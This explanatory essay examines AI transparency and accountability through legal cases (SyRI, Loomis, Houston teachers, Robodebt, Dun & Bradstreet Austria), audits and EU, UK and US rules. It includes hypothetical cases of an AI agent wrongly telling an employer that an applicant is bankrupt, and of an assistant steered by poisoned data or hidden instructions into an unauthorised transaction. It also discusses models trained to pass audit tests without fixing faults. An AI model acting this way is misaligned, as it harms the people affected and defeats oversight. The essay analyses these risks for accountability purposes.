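The lender might also let the model act as an agent that requests an applicant's credit record, searches the web for her employer and writes to her for missing documents before making its recommendation. During the search, the model might find a bankruptcy notice for someone else with the same name and recommend refusal.

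A manager who reads only the last page may find the recommendation reasonable. The mistake happened several steps earlier, and a log of the agent's searches and the pages it opened would reveal it, even though nobody can follow how the network chose them. An agent can therefore be easier to check than a model that answers in one step, provided someone keeps the log. The log would still not show why the agent took the notice to be about this applicant.

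Checking afterwards may also be too late. If the agent has already told the employer about the supposed bankruptcy, a good explanation won't undo the harm. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that organisations need to oversee agents while they run, and be able to restrict or stop them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor might look for mistakes or unauthorised actions and then alert a person or trigger an automatic safeguard. Monitorability is a more modest goal than intelligibility, because a lender can block all of an AI agent's messages to employers without knowing why the agent tried to send them. But AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and poorly understood,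 and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### What do people want to know about these models?

In their survey, published in November 2026, Smith and colleagues also asked end-users, builders and policymakers about 13 transparency features of generative AI, ranging from source citations to independent audits. The three groups considered the features about equally important, but end-users were much less likely to say that the tools they used had them.

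| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who say a feature is available | 47% | 65% | 60% |

Smith and colleagues measure unmet needs by subtracting availability from importance. In all three groups, the items with the largest gaps included labels showing how confident the system is in an answer, information about training data, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. The gap for confidence labels was 55 points among end-users and about 30 in the other two groups.

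The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because a rating of importance and a percentage of users are different kinds of number. Availability also refers to what people believe is available. For independent audits, 121 of the 400 respondents didn't know whether they were available, and the calculation leaves them out. The differences between the three groups are more informative than any single gap, since all the groups answered the same questions.

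People's priorities also changed with the situation. In a low-stakes task, 12% of end-users put a statement of what the system should not be used for among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when the question was about health. The share of builders who picked at least one governance feature, such as audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose a model for a product.

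In the low-stakes task, all three groups most often chose sources, a plain explanation and a confidence label, none of which requires publishing the model's weights. A closed model that cites its sources may therefore be more useful to a loan applicant than an open-source model that doesn't, even though a researcher can learn far more from the open-source one. A confidence label would help the applicant only if it were accurate, so someone would have to check that about 90% of the answers labelled 90% certain are right.

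## What can be established at each level when someone must answer for a decision?

To hold an organisation to account before a court or another forum in Bovens's sense, a person has to learn that software played a part, find out why it decided as it did, show that the decision was wrong, work out who is responsible and obtain a remedy. How far a refused loan applicant could get depends partly on the level of transparency:

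| Step | Full transparency | Limited transparency | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that software played a part | Yes, if she knows the published rule applied to her | Only if the lender tells her | Only if the lender tells her |
| Find out why it decided | Yes, by following the rule | Partly, from the reasons or logs she gets | No, unless she can run tests |
| Show that it was wrong | She can redo the sum, but needs other evidence that the rule is unfair | She can correct any false facts that she sees | Only if the result is plainly wrong or tests reveal a pattern |
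| Work out who is responsible | Partly, since a rule doesn't show who approved it | Partly, if the logs are good | Usually only the organisation that issued the decision |

The remedy depends at every level on the law and on who has to prove what.

### A fraud check that nobody had to announce

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined files from several authorities, covering up to 17 categories of data, and gave people points for warning signs, such as a bank balance that had grown sharply within a year. If the points passed a threshold and an analyst agreed, the authorities filed a risk report, which they could keep for two years. They had to announce each project in the official gazette, but did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed.

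This made it hard for individuals to sue. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled two individuals' claims inadmissible because they had offered no facts suggesting that SyRI had processed their data. People will rarely have such facts if nobody notifies them. The case went ahead because human-rights and privacy organisations could sue in the public interest.

The government told the court that SyRI was only a "simple decision tree". But it kept the warning signs and the model secret, even from the judges, so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore couldn't check the claim, and the system was a black box to them even though a decision tree can be among the easiest models to follow.

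The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. Its English summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, calls the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges also objected to the amount of data and the lack of an independent review before each project. They didn't require publication and left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for the secrecy.

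The organisations won without showing that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The government had to justify its intrusion into people's lives, so its secrecy weakened its case.

### Checking the facts but not the formula

Eric Loomis knew that software called COMPAS had assessed him. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with his COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to 11 years, six of them in prison.

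Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he couldn't challenge a COMPAS score whose formula was a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court denied his request. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, including his 12 prior arrests, and the court held that he could have corrected any mistakes there. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

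Checking the answers can expose a clerk's mistake but not an error in the formula. Suppose a loan applicant has a debt ratio of 10% and one missed payment. Under the loan formula from earlier, her score is −3 + 0.4 + 0.8 = −1.8, which gives a risk of 0.14, so the lender should approve her. If a programmer typed 8 instead of 0.8, her risk would be above 0.99 and the lender would refuse her, even though a letter listing her debt ratio and missed payment would be correct.

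The secrecy also left the two sides arguing about what COMPAS did. Loomis believed it counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court didn't need to settle this, because Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on his sex, but he failed to do so.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. These rules make the judge answer for the sentence. But a score can influence a judge who sincerely believes it made no difference, and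 the warnings would not reveal that influence.

### Scores that not even the school district could check

Teachers in Houston also faced a secret formula, but they did better in court. From 2011 the school district rated them partly on their students' progress in standardised tests, which the company SAS calculated with its own software. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS did this. The district classed teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. One expert saw no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99.

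The district admitted that any teacher who tried to reproduce her score would fail. The union's expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Each score also depended on other students' results, so a teacher would have needed everyone's data to check her own. If the district found a mistake, it didn't promptly correct it, because that would have meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

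In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court had ruled this unfair. The teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The court thought that a public body should drop a policy of secret scoring if it is incompatible with a fair procedure, but that SAS should not have to give up its secrets.

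The teachers also complained that even correctly calculated scores were a poor measure of teaching. The court threw out this complaint before trial because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It did let the teachers go to trial over whether they could check the calculations.

The case settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

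The Houston court described Loomis's score as a "non-determinative factor", which probably explains much of the difference between the rulings. Houston had made low scores an official ground for dismissal, and the court didn't believe that anyone hearing a teacher's case could ignore them. The cases were also at different stages, since the Houston court only had to decide whether the teachers' evidence justified a trial, whereas Loomis wanted to undo a sentence. Still, the comparison suggests that a secret score is easier to defend in court when the organisation can say it hardly affected the decision.

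### A rule that anyone could follow

A readable rule can also do great harm. In the mid-2010s the Australian government began using a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight unless they could show otherwise.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She earned nothing while on benefits, but the rule treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she appeared to owe money. To prove otherwise, she might need payslips from years earlier.

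Seeing the problem requires only dividing by 26, and critics were explaining it publicly by early 2017. The government kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

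Rystrøm and colleagues note that hand-coded systems make decisions easier to trace but also diffuse accountability, because discretion moves from individual officials into the software. Under Robodebt, a person who received a debt demand had to disprove it, often when no official had checked her case. Knowing the rule was of limited use to her until a court was ready to judge it.

### What can outside auditors find?

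Most people who receive a decision can't test the system behind it, but an auditor may be able to test it for them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Testing with this access works on any kind of model, and the results show how the system actually behaves, which a company's documents may not. If the earlier test, which submits the same letter under different names, shows a consistent difference, the auditor has good evidence that names affect the lender's decisions.

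Finding no fault is much weaker evidence than finding one. Casper and colleagues point out that tests of inputs and outputs can show that a fault exists but can't guarantee that there are no others. Suppose a fault affects one applicant in 1,000. There is about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) that 3,000 random test applications will all miss it. If the fault appears only when a letter contains a particular rare phrase, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

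The results also depend on what the auditor thinks to test. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test in advance can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. If the company puts a filter between the model and its users, an auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model itself is safe.

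Auditors with access to the inside of a model can search for faults more efficiently, because they can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output. They can also look for stronger evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples in which it doesn't, while one with white-box access can check whether the user's politics are detectable in the model's internal activity. If they aren't, the model is unlikely to be using them, though the methods for checking are imperfect.

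Documents help more with assigning blame. A developer's internal test reports can show that it knew about a bias before release and what it did about it. Black-box tests can't show whether a company ignored a warning or never looked for the problem.

Companies often object that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could work on the developer's premises or analyse the model through an interface that prevents copying, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. In the Loomis and Houston cases, such an arrangement might have allowed an independent auditor to examine the formulas without publishing them.

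### Who caused the damage?

An audit examines what a system might do, whereas an investigator has to establish what it did on a particular occasion. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, the financial firm's assistant promotes the fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have tampered with the training data, planted a false document in the firm's files or hidden instructions in a message. A model update or weak transaction controls could also be to blame, and different people would be responsible depending on the cause.

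The three investigators reach different conclusions:

| Investigator | What the evidence supports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer, with white-box access | The steering came from tampered examples in the data used to adapt the model | High |
| The financial firm, with grey-box access | A suspect document in its files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and its own checks ran as configured | Medium |
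| A regulator, with black-box access | The assistant behaved harmfully in a systematic way, but the cause could be the model or what people fed into it | Low |

The confidence levels are the two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and they say nobody has tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications, not automatic proof, so even the developer's finding is less certain than "high" suggests.

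Investigators often first need the evidence that disappears fastest. The model's working memory may last only for a single request, and the full text it received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Training data last much longer, but the developer holds them. The people who first notice the harm therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. The developer can, but it may also be to blame. In the invented case, the developer finds the fault in its own model, but a real company might search less hard or not disclose what it finds.

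By the time the regulator arrives, the developer has also updated the model, so any new tests would run on a different version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that connects each output to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it.

Even with low confidence about the cause, the regulator can still show that the firm's assistant gave clients harmful advice, which may be enough to make the firm switch it off. The regulator would need better access to decide whether the firm or the developer should pay.

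### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A lender may be willing to prove that it applied one rule to everyone but unwilling to publish the rule. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using cryptography for this. Applied to the lender, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters computed from its rule and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender can't later swap in a different rule that matches it.
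2. For each applicant, the lender makes similar commitments to her data and to its decision.
3. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use this to check that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that decision, but it reveals neither the rule nor the data.
4. The lender shows the applicant her own data so that she can confirm that they match the commitment. If a court later orders it to reveal the rule, the court can check that it is the one the lender committed to.

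This would catch a lender that secretly used a harsher formula for some applicants. It might also have given Houston's teachers much of what they needed, because they could have confirmed that SAS had applied one fixed method to the right data even if the method stayed secret.

The proof shows that the lender followed the rule it committed to, not that the rule is good. A lender could commit to refusing everyone from a certain district and then prove that it had done so consistently. If a programmer had typed 8 instead of 0.8 before the lender made its commitment, the proof would confirm that the same mistake had affected everyone. The lender could also prove something about the rule itself, for example that it ignores applicants' names. Kroll and colleagues think that such tools can help prevent some kinds of discrimination, but someone has to decide which properties to demand, and a rule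 that ignores names can still use postcodes as a stand-in. Kroll's summary of the method, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, presents the proofs as evidence for legal and political oversight, in which people would still have to judge the rule.

Organisations have to prepare in advance to answer for a decision. Desai explains in *Algorithms and the Law* that no tool can find every possible crash in every program, so developers who want firm guarantees have to write programs that people can analyse. They also need to keep a log if anyone is to review a decision afterwards.

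The proofs also take extra computing power. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an early version for machine learning that handled logistic regression, which would be enough for the loan formula but not for a language model. Even large institutions can sometimes manage the extra computation. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* presents a related scheme for secret surveillance orders, in which judges, police and companies publish commitments, and reports that it would run efficiently at the scale of the US federal courts.

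### Is accountability possible without transparency?

Many writers say that accountability requires transparency. *On the path to the future*, an article about the EU's draft AI Act, calls transparency a necessary condition for people to exercise their procedural rights, though it concedes that transparency alone can't fully correct wrongs. The claim that transparency is necessary is too strong if transparency means insight into how a system reaches its decisions.

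Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't careless. Suppose the lender's AI agent, which confused an applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name, told her employer that she was bankrupt, and she lost her job. Under this rule, she would have to show that the lender's agent sent the message, that it was false and that she lost her job because of it. She would need a copy of the message, but not the model's weights or even the agent's log. The lender would also have a reason to test the agent, since it would have to pay whatever caused the mistake.

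Strict liability works less well for a simple refusal. The lender doesn't owe her a loan, so she would still have to show that the refusal was wrong. If the law makes a company liable only for a defective product, she may also need technical evidence of the defect. Casper and colleagues note that, for this reason, liability rules may require companies to disclose evidence.

Regulators can also judge a system by its results, as Cofone and Strandburg propose. In the earlier example with two groups of applicants, the lender refused 420 people in group B, 240 of whom were creditworthy. So 57% of the refusals in group B were mistakes, compared with 33% in group A (80 of 240). A regulator wouldn't need to see the formula to order the lender to reconsider all 420 cases, if it had the power to do so. But no applicant could learn from these figures whether she was among the 240, and someone would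 have to check that the lender had counted honestly.

Both approaches depend on people knowing what the system did and to whom. Neither would have helped someone who didn't know that SyRI had produced a risk report on her. Accountability therefore requires some transparency, but information about a system's use and results can be enough, and an organisation can provide that even for a black box. A complaint about the reasons for a decision requires more. Loomis could not learn from compensation or error rates whether his score was higher because he is a man. Someone would have to examine the formula or run it again with his sex changed.

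## What do laws require at each level?

Lawmakers impose separate transparency duties depending on how risky a use is, what kind of system it involves and who should receive the information. They seldom grade systems by how transparent they are. The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of them.

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a software company trains a neural network to judge loan applications and sells it to a lender, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. They have different duties, only some of which benefit an applicant who is refused a loan.

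### "Limited risk" is not limited transparency

Summaries of the Act often divide AI into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk systems. A limited-risk system does not necessarily have limited transparency, because the risk categories depend on how much harm a use could do rather than on what an audience can find out about the system. The duties for limited-risk systems are all about transparency, and the European Commission also describes the category as systems that pose "transparency risks". That name is clearer, because the worry is that people won't realise they are talking to a machine or looking at an AI-generated picture.

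A chatbot that suggests recipes belongs in this category even if it is a complete black box to users. The lender's software is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes judging people's creditworthiness, and it would remain so even if the lender published everything about it. The categories also overlap. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the transparency duties apply whatever a system's risk class, so a high-risk system that chats with applicants has to meet both sets of rules.

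The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's fixed rule would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it did far more damage than most chatbots.

### Instructions and logs for high-risk systems

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the lender must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but they don't have to include the reasons for a decision. The IEEE standard requires those reasons at level 4 and above for investigators.

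The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to give the lender instructions for use. These must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could make it less accurate, the measures for human oversight and how to read the logs.

The system must be transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the lender does not need to be able to follow its decision logic. For example, a lender might know how often applicants with a predicted risk of 0.35 default without knowing why the network gave a particular applicant that score.

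Article 13 also makes some of the most useful disclosures conditional. The provider has to describe how well the system performs for particular groups only "when appropriate", and what the system can do to explain its output only "where applicable". Cofone and Strandburg's test relies on error rates for each group, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

The applicant does not receive the instructions or the logs. Under Article 26, the lender will have to tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her. The people SyRI screened for fraud received no such notice.

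None of this applies yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act's text, gives new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit, hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and missing guidance.

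Some systems may never have to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the lender installs its software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the duties might never apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) warned in April that the delay could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. The criticism is fair because every month of delay exempts more systems.

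### Telling people that they face AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, it divides the work between providers and deployers:

- Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, audio, video and text.
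- Deployers must tell people when they are using emotion recognition on them or sorting them by biometric data.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. Ordinary editing tools and some police uses are exempt.

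Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, gives examples from the Commission's guidelines. A realistic video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't, because nobody would take it for a real event.

Article 50 gives the loan applicant little protection. If she asks a chatbot on the lender's website about interest rates, she must be able to tell that it is a chatbot. But if a neural network scores her application in the background, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her, because she hasn't interacted with it. The guidelines also exclude customer-service staff who use AI to help them answer, so a clerk wouldn't have to tell her about the AI even if it supplied every answer.

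The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already fills part of this gap by requiring the lender to tell her if it makes the decision by automated means alone.

### Documents for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide different information to regulators, businesses and the public. Regulators can request technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model. Businesses that build on the model must get enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

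In the Commission's template for the public summary, companies list the main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most content, but not individual works. An author might learn that a company collected text from a site that hosts her novel, but she still couldn't be certain that the novel was in the training data.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Digital Omnibus did not change those dates. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's redline, it can also demand their documentation and request access to the model, including source code. The Commission can therefore get close to white-box access to a model, although the public gets only a few pages about its data.

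### What explanation is a refused customer owed?

The applicant's strongest right to an explanation today comes from the GDPR, and a dispute over a phone contract shows what it includes. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and that anything more was a trade secret. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although it had apparently told the phone company the opposite.

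In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling, but it decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had given CK nothing further. She went back to court, where an expert said she should receive at least:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
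- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court ruled that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, as the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. A company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complicated.

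The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The lender with the two-factor formula could tell her that it would have approved her at a debt ratio of 33%. It could also restate the formula for her as a simple rule. She would learn more from the rule, but the judgment doesn't clearly entitle her to it. The judgment also doesn't settle which changes the lender must mention, so the lender might pick one she can't act on.

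The ruling is harder to apply to a neural network. The lender can still say truthfully what would have changed the result, but it may not know what "principles" the network applied. If courts take that requirement seriously, lenders will have a legal reason to prefer models they can explain.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

The agency couldn't refuse CK just by claiming that the information was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

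This is a large improvement on the SyRI case, in which even the judges never saw the model. It also helps with a weakness in the right to an explanation, because CK can't easily tell whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had worried that companies could give people false information. The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so CK may never see the formula. But an authority that sees it can compare it with what the agency told her.

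The right to this explanation covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. If a loan officer reads the score but makes up her own mind, the applicant probably has no right to this explanation.

CK's case also shows how long enforcing the right can take. She won a final ruling in 2019, but in February 2025 the Court of Justice was still explaining what the agency had to tell her, and it left the Austrian court to decide the dispute. Few people would spend more than five years in court over a phone contract. A separate EU proposal would amend the GDPR, but Kowalski reported in August 2026 that lawmakers were still negotiating it.

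### A newer right that may not work yet

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when a decision seriously affects a person and the deployer based that decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain to that person the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Article 86 would help the applicant whose loan officer made the final choice, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the right's practical effect may be small because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right and wants it to do more. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to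 explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 now. The Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

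The exemption for older systems is an even bigger obstacle. Read literally, it exempts high-risk systems already in use from the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter, until someone significantly changes their design after the new starting date. On that reading, Article 86 is in force, but no applicant can rely on it before December 2027. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, but until one does, a refused applicant would be better off using the GDPR if the decision was automated.

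### California, Britain and Washington

California's rules mostly cover companies that build large models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing such a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

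SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. The company first decides what to remove, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* an authority or court must decide. SB 53's computing threshold is a rough guide to risk, since a better training method could produce an equally capable model with less computing power.

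California's AB 2013, in force since the same date, covers generative AI of any size released in 2022 or later and available to people in the state. Developers must publish a general summary of their training data, similar to the EU's public summary, including its sources, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works, and whether they bought or licensed it. Neither Californian law requires anyone to tell the refused applicant why she was refused.

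The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to public bodies that use "algorithmic tools". Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer part for specialists on how the tool works, what data it uses and what risks it carries. The term "algorithmic tools" is broad enough that it could include a simple calculator like Robodebt, which the AI Act would leave out.

The British government made the standard mandatory for central government in 2024, through policy rather than an Act of Parliament. It applies to tools that affect decisions or deal directly with the public, with some exemptions. For other public bodies, including local councils, it is only a recommendation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

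The number of published records is some of the best evidence that any of these duties changes behaviour. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That implies there were only six a year earlier, although the standard had existed since 2021. By August 2026 there were 136 records from 73 public bodies, according to Tesseract Academy, a private organisation that collected them from the government's website. Nobody outside government can tell how many tools are missing, so the count doesn't give a compliance rate.

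The US federal government wants information for itself. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

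This makes the models more transparent to officials but not to anyone else. The Information reported in November 2026 that the government wouldn't disclose details of the arrangement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public therefore can't use the tests to judge the models, or assess the tests themselves.

### Are organisations complying?

It is too early to tell whether companies are complying with most of these duties. Article 50 has applied for only four months, and the main duties for high-risk systems haven't begun. The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that companies disclosed little in 2025. But its criteria aren't the law's, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

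Enforcement in the EU also depends on national authorities, which some governments haven't appointed yet. Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act may complain to the authority that supervises AI products in their country. Governments had to appoint these authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that several still hadn't.

### Which duty amounts to full transparency?

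The table places each duty on the three levels according to what its recipients get.

| Duty | Who receives the information | In force in December 2026? | Level for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 13: logs and instructions | The deployer | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Limited |
| AI Act, Article 50: notices and labels | People who deal with AI or see its output | Yes | Black box, but people know that it is AI |
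| AI Act, Article 53: documents | Regulators and businesses that build on the model | Yes, but older models have until August 2027 | Limited |
| AI Act, Article 53: summary of training data | The public | Yes, but older models have until August 2027 | Limited |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | The person affected | Formally yes, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 | Limited |
| GDPR: explanation of automated decisions | The person affected | Yes | Limited |
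| California's SB 53 and AB 2013 | The public, with incident reports to the state | Yes | Limited |
| UK recording standard | The public | Yes, for central government | Limited |
| US access before release | The federal government | Yes, officially voluntary | Limited |

None of these duties requires full transparency towards the person affected. Only the GDPR and Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitle a refused applicant to an explanation of her own case, and neither guarantees her the full logic behind the decision.

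The GDPR comes closest to requiring full transparency, though how close depends on the model. If the lender uses the two-factor formula, a clear explanation of the principles it applied could give the applicant the whole rule, and therefore full transparency. If it uses a large neural network, she can expect at most an honest account of which facts counted and what would have changed the result.

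## Does more transparency make people trust AI more?

Making an AI system more transparent sometimes makes people trust it more, but the effect tends to be small, and experiments often find none. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people got the result they expected and on what they learn from the extra information. When people say they used AI in their own work, others usually trust them less.

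### Three ways to announce a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an early experiment inspired by a university class whose teaching assistants had graded unevenly. Students with harsh graders were upset until the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. They became upset again when the instructor showed them their original grades beside the adjusted ones.

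The experiment took place in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades because some learners graded more harshly or less accurately than others. Kizilcec randomly gave 103 learners one of three messages:

- **Low transparency:** the final grade, described simply as the grade they had received from their peers.
- **Medium transparency:** the final grade and a short explanation of how the algorithm corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy.
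- **High transparency:** the same explanation, plus the grade from each peer and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Transparency had no significant effect overall, but the pattern differed for learners whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

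| Average trust (0 to 6) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grade than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About the grade expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec argues that people who get what they expected have little reason to study how a system works. Disappointed people look for a justification and may accept a bad result if the procedure seems fair. Seeing the individual grades may have undone this effect by confusing learners or drawing their attention back to the bad result. Learners did report understanding the system better when they saw only the explanation than when they also saw the individual grades.

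If this is right, a refused loan applicant might trust the lender more after reading how it judges everyone, but less after reading a page of figures about her own refusal. But the evidence is weak. The published statistics imply that most of the six groups had only 15 to 20 people, so the rise in trust among disappointed learners, from 3.02 to 3.72, could well be chance. Among learners who got the grade they expected, trust was lower with the explanation (3.70) than without it (4.18). Kizilcec treats this as no real change, although the difference is about two-thirds the size of the rise among disappointed learners.

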